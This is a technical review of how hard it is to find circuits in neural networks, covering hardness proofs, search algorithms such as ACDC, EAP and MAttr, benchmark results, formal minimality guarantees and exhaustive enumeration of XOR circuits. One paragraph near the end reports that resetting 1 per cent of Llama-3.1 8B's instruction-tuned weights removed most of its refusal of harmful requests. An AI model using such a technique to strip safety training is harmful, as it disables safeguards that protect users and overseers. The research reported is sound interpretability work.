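Adolfi and colleagues prove their results for multi-layer perceptrons, plain feedforward networks like the MLPs inside a transformer, and they treat each neuron as a separate component. They define several things that a researcher might mean by a circuit, including these:

- A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network after the removal of all other neurons.
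- A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so that removing it breaks them all.
- A patched circuit is a set of neurons that can impose the network's response to one input on its runs on others. If the researcher copies these neurons' values from a run on input y into a run on input x, the output becomes the one for y, and this holds for every x in a given set.

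In the OR gate, A alone is a sufficient circuit, and so is B (leaving aside C, which every circuit must contain). The smallest necessary circuit is A and B together. In the AND gate, the only sufficient circuit contains both inputs, and either input alone is a necessary circuit.

### Finding a small circuit for a single input

Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide, given a network, one input and a number u, whether there is a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons. This is the least demanding version of the task.

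NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a quick method for solving any one of them would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP. The hardness results here depend on the standard conjecture that no such method exists.

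You prove a new problem hard by translating a known hard problem into it. One problem that Adolfi and colleagues translate is the clique problem, which asks whether a group of people contains k who all know one another. In outline, the network for k = 3 has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances and an output neuron. Each pair neuron fires only if both of its people's neurons fire, and the output neuron fires if at least three pair neurons do.

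A sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons must contain the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three pair neurons, which leaves room for at most three people. If three people form three pairs of acquaintances, they all know one another. So the network contains a sufficient circuit of this size exactly when the group contains three people who all know one another. Finding three such people is easy, but the same construction works for any number k, and nobody knows a quick method for large k.

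This network has only four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, however many people there are, and all its connection weights are 0 or 1. The difficulty evidently does not come from depth. Adolfi and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. They prove, assuming another standard conjecture, that no method for finding a circuit has a running time that grows steeply only with the size of the circuit and slowly with the size of the network. This holds even if the running time may also grow steeply with the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, and the size of its weights and biases.

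Accepting an approximate answer does not help in general either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out quick methods that always return a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest. They also rule out schemes that let the user get as close to the smallest size as they like, in percentage terms, by spending more computing time. Similar hardness results apply to methods that use randomness or that may fail on a small number of networks of each size.

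The problem is again NP-complete for patched circuits on a given set of inputs, so replacing zeros with values from real runs does not make it easier in this sense. Finding a small necessary circuit is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and may be harder, because the definition of a necessary circuit refers to every sufficient circuit in the network.

### Checking a circuit on every input

A global circuit has to match the network on every possible input, so even checking a proposed circuit is hard. One input where they disagree is enough to refute it, but confirming it requires showing that no such input exists. A network with 20 binary input variables has about a million possible inputs, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰. GPT-2 reads text in chunks called tokens, drawn from a list of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens, roughly as many as there are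 subsets of GPT-2 small's components.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small global circuit is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that complexity theorists think is larger. Problems in this class have the form "is there an x such that a given condition holds for every y?" Here x is the circuit and y is the input.

Their proof again uses a translation, this time from a problem about lists of rules. The list covers every possible case, as "if it is raining" and "if it is not raining" do together. The problem is whether one can delete all but k of the rules and still cover every case. In the corresponding network, each rule has a pair of neurons, and the output is always 1 because some rule always applies. A global circuit corresponds to a shorter list that still covers every case, and whoever proposes one has to show that it does.

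Researchers can efficiently translate the search for a local circuit, but not for a global one, into the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This matters in practice because satisfiability software often copes well with large NP-complete problems.

Adolfi and colleagues also think the difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test inputs but fails on others. The theorem does explain why nobody has a fast general test to rule out such failures. But many illusions may have the simpler cause that the test inputs were too narrow, as they were for the h1 circuit in the |x1 − x2| network.

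Counting the sufficient circuits of a given size for one input is also hard. The problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Someone who has found one small circuit therefore has no quick general way to count the others of that size that would also suffice.

| Task | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
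| Find a small patched circuit | NP-complete | at least as hard as NP |
| Find a small necessary circuit | at least as hard as NP | at least as hard as NP |
| Count the sufficient circuits of a given size | #P-complete | at least as hard as #P |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | quick | unknown |

### What the difficulty consists of

All these theorems assume that the researcher knows every weight, can remove or patch any set of neurons, and faces no hidden variables or noise. One run of the network is enough to check whether a candidate local circuit works on a given input. Finding a local circuit is hard only because there are so many candidates to search. Adolfi and colleagues note that their local proofs still work if the network ignores its input, and they describe selecting a subcircuit as the combinatorial "heart" of the problem.

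For global circuits, verification belongs on the argument's list of remaining tasks, along with search, the choice of an objective, and compression. Even if the researcher already has a circuit and a precise objective, confirming that the circuit meets the objective may take an infeasible amount of computing. This is not structure identification, because the graph and every weight are known. But a researcher with complete access to a network can still be ignorant of a fact that its code determines. In practice, the researcher tests a sample of inputs and infers how the circuit behaves on the rest.

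### Quasi-minimal circuits

The local problem becomes easy if the goal is a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit instead of a minimal one. Every neuron in a minimal sufficient circuit is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit fails without it. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if the researcher knows at least one breaking point in it. The other neurons may be superfluous.

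Binary search can find a sufficient circuit with a breaking point. The search puts the neurons in any order, and each test removes some number of them from the start of that order. With none removed, the network gives the right output, and with all removed it does not. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the first test removes 500. If the output is still right, the next test removes 750, and if it is wrong, 250. Each test halves the range between a number known to work and a number known to fail, so after about ten tests the two numbers differ by one. The neurons that remain at the working number form a sufficient circuit, and the next neuron in the order is a breaking point because removing it too makes the output wrong.

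The search space is as large as before, but almost any path through it leads to an acceptable answer. The guarantee is correspondingly weak, since the procedure can return the entire network as its circuit if the first neuron in the order is indispensable. A better order, such as one based on gradients, makes a small circuit more likely but does not guarantee one.

Adolfi and colleagues use this result to interpret the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, which removes one component at a time and keeps the removal if the output changes little. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why it often returns something useful that is not as small as it could be. (Stronger kinds of minimality are possible, such as requiring every single component to be a breaking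 point.)

Another of their problems is to determine whether the output survives the removal of each subset, up to some size, of a given set of neurons. This is manageable when the researcher already has a short list of candidates, because the computation grows exponentially only with the size of that list. For a set of 11, the number of name movers and known backups in GPT-2 small, there are at most 2,048 subsets to test. This is one reason why finding a circuit's rough location is so useful.

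### Brains and causal graphs

Neuroscientists face a version of the same problem. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) studies which sets of neurons, in networks of simple on-off neurons, are enough to keep a behaviour going and which are vital to it. These definitions closely resemble those of sufficient and necessary circuits. Earlier work had shown that finding the smallest such sets is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The paper proves that several of these problems, including finding the smallest set that is enough, are PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time, and it contains both NP and Σ₂ᵖ.

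The extra difficulty comes from loops. In a brain, a neuron's activity can affect its own later activity, so predicting whether an output neuron will ever fire may require following the circuit through a very long series of states. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ of them. Sharma and Srivastava show that this prediction is PSPACE-complete on its own, before anyone has removed a neuron, even if each neuron has at most six connections. In a feedforward network, each neuron computes its value once and the run is over. A biologist with a perfect wiring diagram could therefore find it infeasible to work out what a single experiment would do, whereas someone studying a network can simply run it. (A language model that writes a long text does read its own earlier output, which creates a loop of sorts, but most circuit research concerns only the next token.)

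Finding the best-fitting causal graph is also hard, even with unlimited data. *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* (Chickering, Meek and Heckerman, 2012; first published in 2003) studies Bayesian networks, which are graphs with a table of probabilities for each variable. It proves that finding the simplest network that reproduces the true distribution exactly is NP-hard, even with an oracle that instantly answers any question about which variables are independent of which. The problem remains NP-hard if no variable in the graph has more than three direct causes.

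*Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. If no variable has more than k neighbours in the graph of N observed variables, then even with hidden common causes, the number of independence tests needed to recover everything that can be learned from the independences grows at most in proportion to N²⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾. For fixed k, this bound is polynomial in N, so the problem is not NP-hard, but for 156 variables and k = 3 the formula gives about 10²² tests.

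The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of graph. In Chickering and colleagues' proof, the graph has only one-way arrows, which cannot neatly represent the dependences that hidden variables create. The researcher has to choose between two awkward arrangements of arrows at many places in the graph, and finding the best combination is hard. Claassen and colleagues allow a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause, so the researcher doesn't face that choice.

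Classical causal discovery was therefore a search problem as well as an identification problem. Researchers with access to a network's weights no longer need to identify the graph, but they still have to search. In both fields, the difficulty of the search depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Asking for a quasi-minimal circuit instead of the smallest one makes the search easier, much as allowing two-headed arrows does in causal discovery.

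### Do the proofs describe trained networks?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. The proof that finding small circuits is NP-complete shows that any quick method would fail on some artificial networks that encode puzzles about acquaintances. Circuits in trained networks might be much easier to find. The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly, while most researchers accept a close match. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

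They give two main replies. The first is that researchers know little about which structures training produces, so it makes sense to start by asking what is solvable without assuming any. The second is that existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary or inconsistent with one another. They take these failures as a sign that circuits are hard to find in real networks too.

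The first reply is reasonable, but it justifies the choice of question more than the relevance of the answer. The second is weaker, because poor results could come from badly chosen objectives or crude algorithms as easily as from inherent difficulty, and a worst-case theorem implies nothing about a particular network. The result on methods that fail only rarely doesn't show that trained networks are hard cases either. Trained networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, so a method could fail on most networks and still work on every trained one. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet software can solve many of the cases people care about.

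Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, although they think the evidence so far is against it, and they say their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. The theorems are most useful for judging what a method can be expected to do. Anyone who claimed to have a fast algorithm for finding the smallest circuit in any network would almost certainly be wrong. A fast algorithm that works only on trained networks has to rely on some property of those networks, which its designers could try to state and test.

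Redundancy might help, because a search is more likely to come across a circuit that produces the behaviour if there are many of them. But as Adolfi and colleagues point out, those circuits may be competing explanations of the behaviour. A network that passes its signal through ten two-input OR gates in different places could have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small sufficient circuits, and a search that stops at the first gives no reason to prefer it to the other 1,023.

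## Tests of search algorithms on trained networks

The hardness theorems don't rule out search methods that work well on the networks people train in practice. Researchers have built dozens of search methods, and most either remove edges one at a time, estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, or train a mask that switches edges on and off. None of these guarantees the smallest circuit, so researchers have to test them to see how well they work.

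GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at the usual level of detail. They outnumber its 12,090 pairs of components because each attention head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), and an earlier component can have an edge to each. The count also includes edges from the text input and to the final output.

### Removing one edge at a time

The algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 is known as ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges in turn, replaces the value on the edge with its value on an altered prompt, and runs the model again. The edge goes for good if

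D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is the part of the graph that remains at that point, D is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold the researcher picks. The algorithm tests each edge once, so GPT-2 small needs up to 32,491 runs of the whole set of prompts.

On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable in other tests. Conmy and colleagues tried it on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced the values on removed edges with values from other inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold, when it replaced them with zeros. In one experiment the result also depended on the order in which ACDC tried the edges, because it never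 reconsiders an edge.

Another weakness of the removal rule is that it limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Thousands of removals, each causing damage just below τ, can therefore leave a circuit that behaves nothing like the model.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces those thousands of runs with some calculus. A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to every internal value, and one backward pass through the network computes all the slopes together. Suppose a component has the value a on the original prompt x and a′ on the altered prompt x′, and let L be the output measure. The drop in L from patching a′ into the original run is then roughly

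score = (a − a′) × ∂L/∂a, with the slope taken at x

For edges, the method is called edge attribution patching (EAP), and the slope is with respect to the receiving component's input along that edge. EAP scores all 32,491 edges with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

The estimate is exact only if the network's output changes linearly between the two values. An example where it fails is the network that computes |x1 − x2|, with (3, 1) as the original input and (1, 4) as the altered one. Patching x2 along its edge into h2 alone changes h2 from 0 to 1 and the output from 2 to 3, so the true score is −1. But h2 is off on (3, 1) and its slope there is zero, so attribution patching gives the edge a score of 0 and misses it.

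Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over n points on the line between the two inputs:

score = (a − a′) × (1/n) Σ ∂L/∂a, with the slopes taken at x′ + (i/n)(x − x′) for i = 1 to n

With n = 5 in the same example, x2 is larger than x1 at two of the five points, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is (1 − 4) × 0.4 = −1.2. The method now finds the edge but slightly overstates its effect, because it moves both inputs along the line together, whereas the real patch moves only one. At this setting, which *MIB* uses, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) needs about five times the computation of EAP. One variant interpolates each layer's activations separately, which multiplies the computation again by the number of layers, for a total of 60 steps in GPT-2 small.

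Both versions still score each edge as if it were the only one to change, so they have the same problem with backups. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that limits attribution methods whose scores add up to the total change in output and combine linearly across models, a class that includes integrated gradients. These methods can do no better than guessing at how a model will respond to a local change in its input. Like the hardness theorems, this is a worst-case result.

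### Training a mask

The third approach makes the circuit itself something to train. Each edge gets a mask value α between 0 and 1, and the component downstream reads α times the edge's normal value plus (1 − α) times its value on the altered prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together to minimise

loss = distance from the full model's behaviour + λ × size of the mask

and the researcher rounds the result to 0 or 1 at the end. Because many edges are partly off at every step, training can in principle pick up effects that appear only when several edges are missing.

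Edge Pruning (2024) draws its mask values from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, so rounding them does less harm. DiscoGP (2024) masks individual weights as well as edges. It also adds a penalty if the network can still do the task without the circuit, which discourages it from leaving out backup components.

The compute needed for mask learning depends on the number of training steps, not the number of edges. Arora and colleagues allowed 5,000 steps in some of their comparisons. With that many steps, GPT-2 small would need 5,000 forward and backward passes, compared with ACDC's 32,491 forward passes. But they report that mask learning needs a lot of manual tuning and can be unstable. Each value of λ also gives a circuit of only one size, so a researcher who wants a range of sizes has to repeat the training for each one. In their tests, this took about 50 times as much compute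 as their own method.

That method, Matryoshka Attribution or MAttr, drops the size penalty. Each training step picks a random circuit size k and sets every mask value to σ(s + c), where s is the edge's learned score, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the constant that makes the mask values add up to k. One run therefore ranks all the edges, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of plain gradient descent the expected scores are a form of integrated gradients, so in this case training a mask begins with a gradient estimate.

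### Scores on a shared benchmark

To compare such methods on equal terms, *MIB* takes a score for every edge and builds circuits from the top-ranked edges at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the graph to all of it. Edges outside the circuit carry values from altered prompts. The benchmark then computes

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer to the altered prompt, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A circuit that prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full network has f = 1. The area under f across sizes is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between f and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), and lower is better.

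The table gives some of the CMD scores for two tasks: completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name, and answering simple multiple-choice questions. The last column comes from a small transformer trained to contain a known circuit. It gives the probability that a true edge of that circuit ranks above an edge outside it, so random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
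|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| A learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The approximations often beat exact patching, the measurement they approximate. *MIB* suggests that exact patching was so slow that it had to run on fewer examples, and that the effect of removing one edge may poorly predict its effect when many edges are removed together. The second explanation can't fully account for the result, since EAP and EAP-IG also score edges separately. The learned mask does not score edges separately, but among these five methods it ranked first only on the known circuit.

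A CMD of 0.03 is easier to reach than it looks. The area is measured on a linear scale of circuit size, so large circuits account for most of it. A method would still score 0.03 if its circuits failed completely at every size up to 2 per cent of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2 small) and worked perfectly from 5 per cent upwards. Harder tasks also leave more room for improvement. The best baseline scored 0.18 for Llama-3.1 8B on the difficult half of a set of school science questions.

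In 2025, three teams submitted eight circuit methods to a public competition built on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that combining methods worked well. One team averaged three gradient-based scores with those from a version of Edge Pruning that started training from the EAP-IG scores, which cut the distance for Qwen on multiple-choice questions to 0.04. Another team noticed that many edges' scores changed sign between samples of prompts. It discarded those edges and chose among the rest by integer programming instead of taking the highest scores. This gave some of the best results in the competition but also one bad one, a distance of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice, where plain EAP had scored 0.09.

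MAttr now has the highest score on the official leaderboard. Arora and colleagues report an average CPR of 5.6 on the hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that copied the full model at every size would score about 1, so the logit difference in favour of the right answer is several times larger in these circuits than in the full model. It is larger because Arora and colleagues trained MAttr to maximise that difference, which is also what the benchmark measures. They point out that CPR lets such overshooting at some sizes hide failures at others, and that a random ranking earns about 0.25 because the largest "circuit" is the whole network. They therefore add a measure called compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit still favours the right answer, averaged so that small circuits count for more. MAttr's advantage is smaller on this measure, where it either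 beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the units.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) then scored the circuits of heads and MLPs that MAttr's developers had released. Across twelve combinations of model and task, these circuits had an average CMD of about 0.92, which is worse than the roughly 0.72 that random rankings of edges get on these tasks. The paper's own method, JuntaLearner, averaged about 0.24. The method with the record CPR therefore does very badly on the benchmark's other measure, and it is hard to say which method searches better without specifying what the search is for.

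### Do searches over sets do better?

JuntaLearner tries to deal with backups. Each training step draws sets of attention heads, patches each set into the model and raises the scores of heads whose sets did the most damage. The sets shrink during training, from 142 heads to 7 in Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. Large sets are more likely to include both a head and its backup, while small ones help distinguish among the heads in a damaging set.

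Training time does not grow with the number of heads. On Llama, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head exactly took 97 minutes. But exact patching was faster on GPT-2 small and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

JuntaLearner gave only a small gain in quality over exact single-head patching. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, with one fixed setting per model, it scored 0.65 for how much of the behaviour disappeared when the circuit was removed, compared with 0.64 for patching. Both scored 0.59 for circuit faithfulness. Tuning JuntaLearner separately for each task raised its scores to 0.67 and 0.61. Its advantage was clearer on Llama, and training on shrinking sets of heads consistently beat training on single heads with the same algorithm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues thus have evidence that interactions between heads matter, but on these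 tasks searching one head at a time achieves most of what a joint search does.

The faster methods err mostly by missing real edges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* compares three methods on sixteen small transformers with known circuits. Missed edges made up 72 per cent of EAP's errors, 75 per cent of EAP-IG's and 81 per cent of those from the paper's own method, the sparse linear approximation. The remaining errors were edges wrongly included. The paper's method had similar accuracy to the other two.

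Heuristic search can still be very useful. Arora and colleagues applied MAttr to the differences in weights between the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and the version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Resetting 1 per cent of the weights to their base values raised the model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, but lowered its score on school mathematics problems only from 81.0 to 79.5. Nobody knows whether a smaller set of weights would do the same, but that hardly matters for this purpose.

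### Four kinds of minimal circuit

It matters more if the circuit is meant as an explanation, because superfluous parts make an explanation misleading. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four guarantees that a search might offer about a faithful circuit, from weakest to strongest:

- Quasi-minimal: at least one component is indispensable.
- Locally minimal: every component is indispensable, in the sense that removing any one of them breaks the circuit.
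- Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks the circuit, so there is no smaller faithful circuit inside it.
- Smallest, or cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

The example network has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes. The nodes are v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = x2 ⊕ x2, which is always 0. Here ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x2 because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. A circuit is faithful if it also outputs x2 on all four inputs, with removed nodes counting as 0.

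The smallest faithful circuit is {v1}. The pair {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because it outputs x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2 = x2 and neither node does this alone. It is twice the size of {v1}, but since it does not contain v1, removing nodes from it cannot produce {v1}. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is only locally minimal. Removing any single node breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together does not, because they cancel.

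The circuit {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, which Hadad and colleagues give as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five nodes breaks it. Without v2, for instance, the output becomes x1 ⊕ x2. The full six-node network is a better example, since it needs v1 but not v6.

The slip shows how weak local minimality can be. Greedy removal on this network deletes v6 and then stops, regardless of the order in which it tries the nodes, because removing any other single node changes the output. It returns five nodes when one would be enough.

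Stronger guarantees also take more tests. With 32,491 edges, the binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about 15 tests, and one greedy pass needs 32,491. Repeating the pass until no more edges can be removed, which ensures local minimality, could take about 528 million tests in the worst case.

### When greedy search cannot get stuck

Greedy removal gets stuck in the XOR network because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The circuit {v1} is faithful, but {v1, v2} is not. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful. They prove that with a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

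Suppose the pass ended at a circuit C, and a smaller faithful circuit C′ lay inside it. Then some component is in C but not in C′. The search must have tried removing this component and kept it because the circuit broke without it. But all of C′ was still present at that point, because the search only removes components and C′ survived to the end. By monotonicity, the circuit should have remained faithful without the component, so the search would have deleted it, which contradicts its being in C.

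Ordinary tests of circuits are not monotonic in general, as the XOR network shows when removed components are set to zero. Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test that can restore monotonicity. The circuit must match the network on every input in one region, for any values of the removed components that inputs in a second region, at least as large, could produce. Returning a component to the circuit can then only narrow the set of values being tested, so the worst-case error cannot increase.

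This argument also requires that the network can produce every combination of values that its components can take separately. Real networks rarely meet this condition, and even the |x1 − x2| network does not, since no input gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 3 together. The condition is even harder to meet with more than one layer, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. No input can combine the first layer's response to one image with the second layer's response to another, unless the second layer responds to both images in the same way. A test may still be monotonic when the condition fails, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

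Monotonicity also offers a way to find the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a necessary circuit, one that shares a member with every faithful circuit, a blocking set. If the test is monotonic, a group of components can be checked with one run: it is a blocking set if the rest of the network is not faithful without it. The smallest faithful circuit is then the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set, known as a minimum hitting set.

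A faithful circuit must hit every blocking set by definition. If a circuit is not faithful, everything outside it forms a blocking set, which the circuit fails to hit. In the OR gate, where C is 1 if A or B is, the blocking sets are {C}, {A, B} and any set that contains one of these. The smallest sets that hit them all are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the smallest circuits.

Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but good software can often do it. The bottleneck is listing the blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues test single components first, then pairs, then triples, and compute the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this hitting set, since blocking sets not yet found can only add requirements. If the hitting set passes the faithfulness test, it is the smallest faithful circuit and the search can stop.

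### What a certificate costs

A circuit that matches the network on a few images may fail on images that look the same to a person. To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They give the circuit and the full network the same input, and the verifier determines whether any input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. The region contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of an original image by at most a small amount, 0.01 for handwritten digits. This test falls between a local test on a finite list of inputs and a global test on all inputs.

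They ran greedy removal in two versions. One checked each removal on three images of the same class, and the other had the verifier certify it over the regions around those images. Both set removed components to zero. Afterwards the verifier checked the first version's circuits too:

| Images | Components | Sampled: held over the region | Sampled: size, time | Certified: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
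| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6, 0.3 s | 15.8, 612 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5, 0.2 s | 19.2, 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9, 0.1 s | 29.6, 991 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8, 0.01 s | 6.8, 180 s |

The certified circuits held over the region in 100 per cent of cases, because the search kept only removals that the verifier had approved. They were only slightly larger than the uncertified ones. On the digits, they had three more neurons on average and took about 2,000 times as much computing time to find, but they were guaranteed to hold over infinitely many images.

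The figure of 19.2 per cent depends heavily on what counts as agreement. That test required the circuit's logit for the correct digit to stay within 2 of the network's. When the circuit only had to keep the correct digit ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, 73 per cent of the sampled circuits passed. Most failures on the stricter test therefore seem to be changes in confidence rather than in the answer. The sampled version was also a weak baseline, because it checked only three unaltered images. Checking a few hundred altered ones would probably close part of the gap with a fraction of the computation a certificate needs.

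Widening the region makes the guarantee slower to obtain and less useful. When pixels could differ by 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the certified circuits contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, which is nearly the whole network.

A second experiment fixed the images and varied the values of the removed components. Of the digit circuits found by setting removed neurons to zero, 58 per cent stayed faithful when those neurons could take any values that slightly altered images would produce, as did 56 per cent of the circuits found by setting them to average values. All the certified circuits again stayed faithful, and this time they were smaller than the others, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. On the photographs, the verifier ran out of time on 31 per cent of the circuits it had to check, and the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters.

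Hadad and colleagues tried the hitting-set method only on the digits network, one image at a time, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Even this took thousands of verifier calls per image, spread over 14 parallel processes. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, as the theory predicts for a monotonic test. Some greedy circuits matched the bound exactly, which proves that greedy search had found a smallest circuit in those cases.

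All of these networks are tiny compared with language models. The one for digits has 10,479 weights, and certifying each removal takes about 18 seconds. At that speed, one greedy pass over GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take almost seven days. It would actually take longer, because verification gets much harder as networks grow, and transformers remain a particular challenge. It is also unclear what the region should be for text, because a word can only be replaced by a different word, whereas a pixel can change by 0.01.

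## Listing every circuit in networks small enough to allow it

A search that returns one circuit doesn't show how many others would pass the same test. Counting them is #P-complete in general, but in a tiny network a computer can try every subset of edges. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Because they could check every circuit, they could test whether the field's usual criteria leave exactly one explanation.

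### One network and its 85 circuits

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, so it should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which makes 18 connections and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of them. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more examples cannot separate the circuits that are right on all four.

Researchers can look for an explanation in two ways. They can first find a circuit that reproduces the network's output, then work out which logic gate each neuron in the circuit implements. Or they can first propose an algorithm, then look for places in the network whose values behave like the algorithm's variables. Together, these approaches involve four searches: for circuits, for interpretations of a circuit, for algorithms, and for mappings of an algorithm onto the network.

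Méloux and colleagues ran all four exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,543 explanations in total. Working in the other order, they found 159 perfect mappings for two candidate algorithms. A second network trained on XOR had 59 circuits.

A smaller XOR network shows how one circuit can have several readings:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2

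| Input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To read h1 as a logic gate, one has to decide which of its values count as "on". h1 is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both do, and a NOR gate if only 0 does. In the same way, h2 is either AND or NAND. With h1 as OR and h2 as AND, the output y could be either "OR but not AND" or the XOR of the two, because these differ only when h1 is off and h2 is on, which no input produces. Two choices for each of h1, h2 and y give the circuit eight readings.

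Some of the average of 535.8 readings per circuit may come from reversing the labels on a neuron, which hardly makes a new explanation. A circuit in the larger network has at most six hidden neurons, so reversed labels can multiply its readings by at most 2⁶ = 64. Dividing 535.8 by 64 still leaves more than eight readings per circuit on average.

The two output gates really do differ, and an intervention can decide between them. Patching h1 from (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so y is −2. "OR but not AND" would output 0 here and XOR would output 1, so the first fits better. Searches that start from an algorithm use this kind of test. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, then checks whether their outputs agree. The share of swaps that produce agreement is called interchange intervention accuracy. All 159 mappings had perfect scores, so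 they had already passed a stricter test than comparing outputs without interventions.

### Wider networks and more tasks

The number of valid explanations grows quickly with network width. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers, one median count rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. These are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3, which excluded the densest ones.

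*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also found that wider layers produce many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on large weights, were only weakly linked to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. A large number of circuits can therefore mean many different mechanisms, or one mechanism with idle parts attached, as in the |x1 − x2| network.

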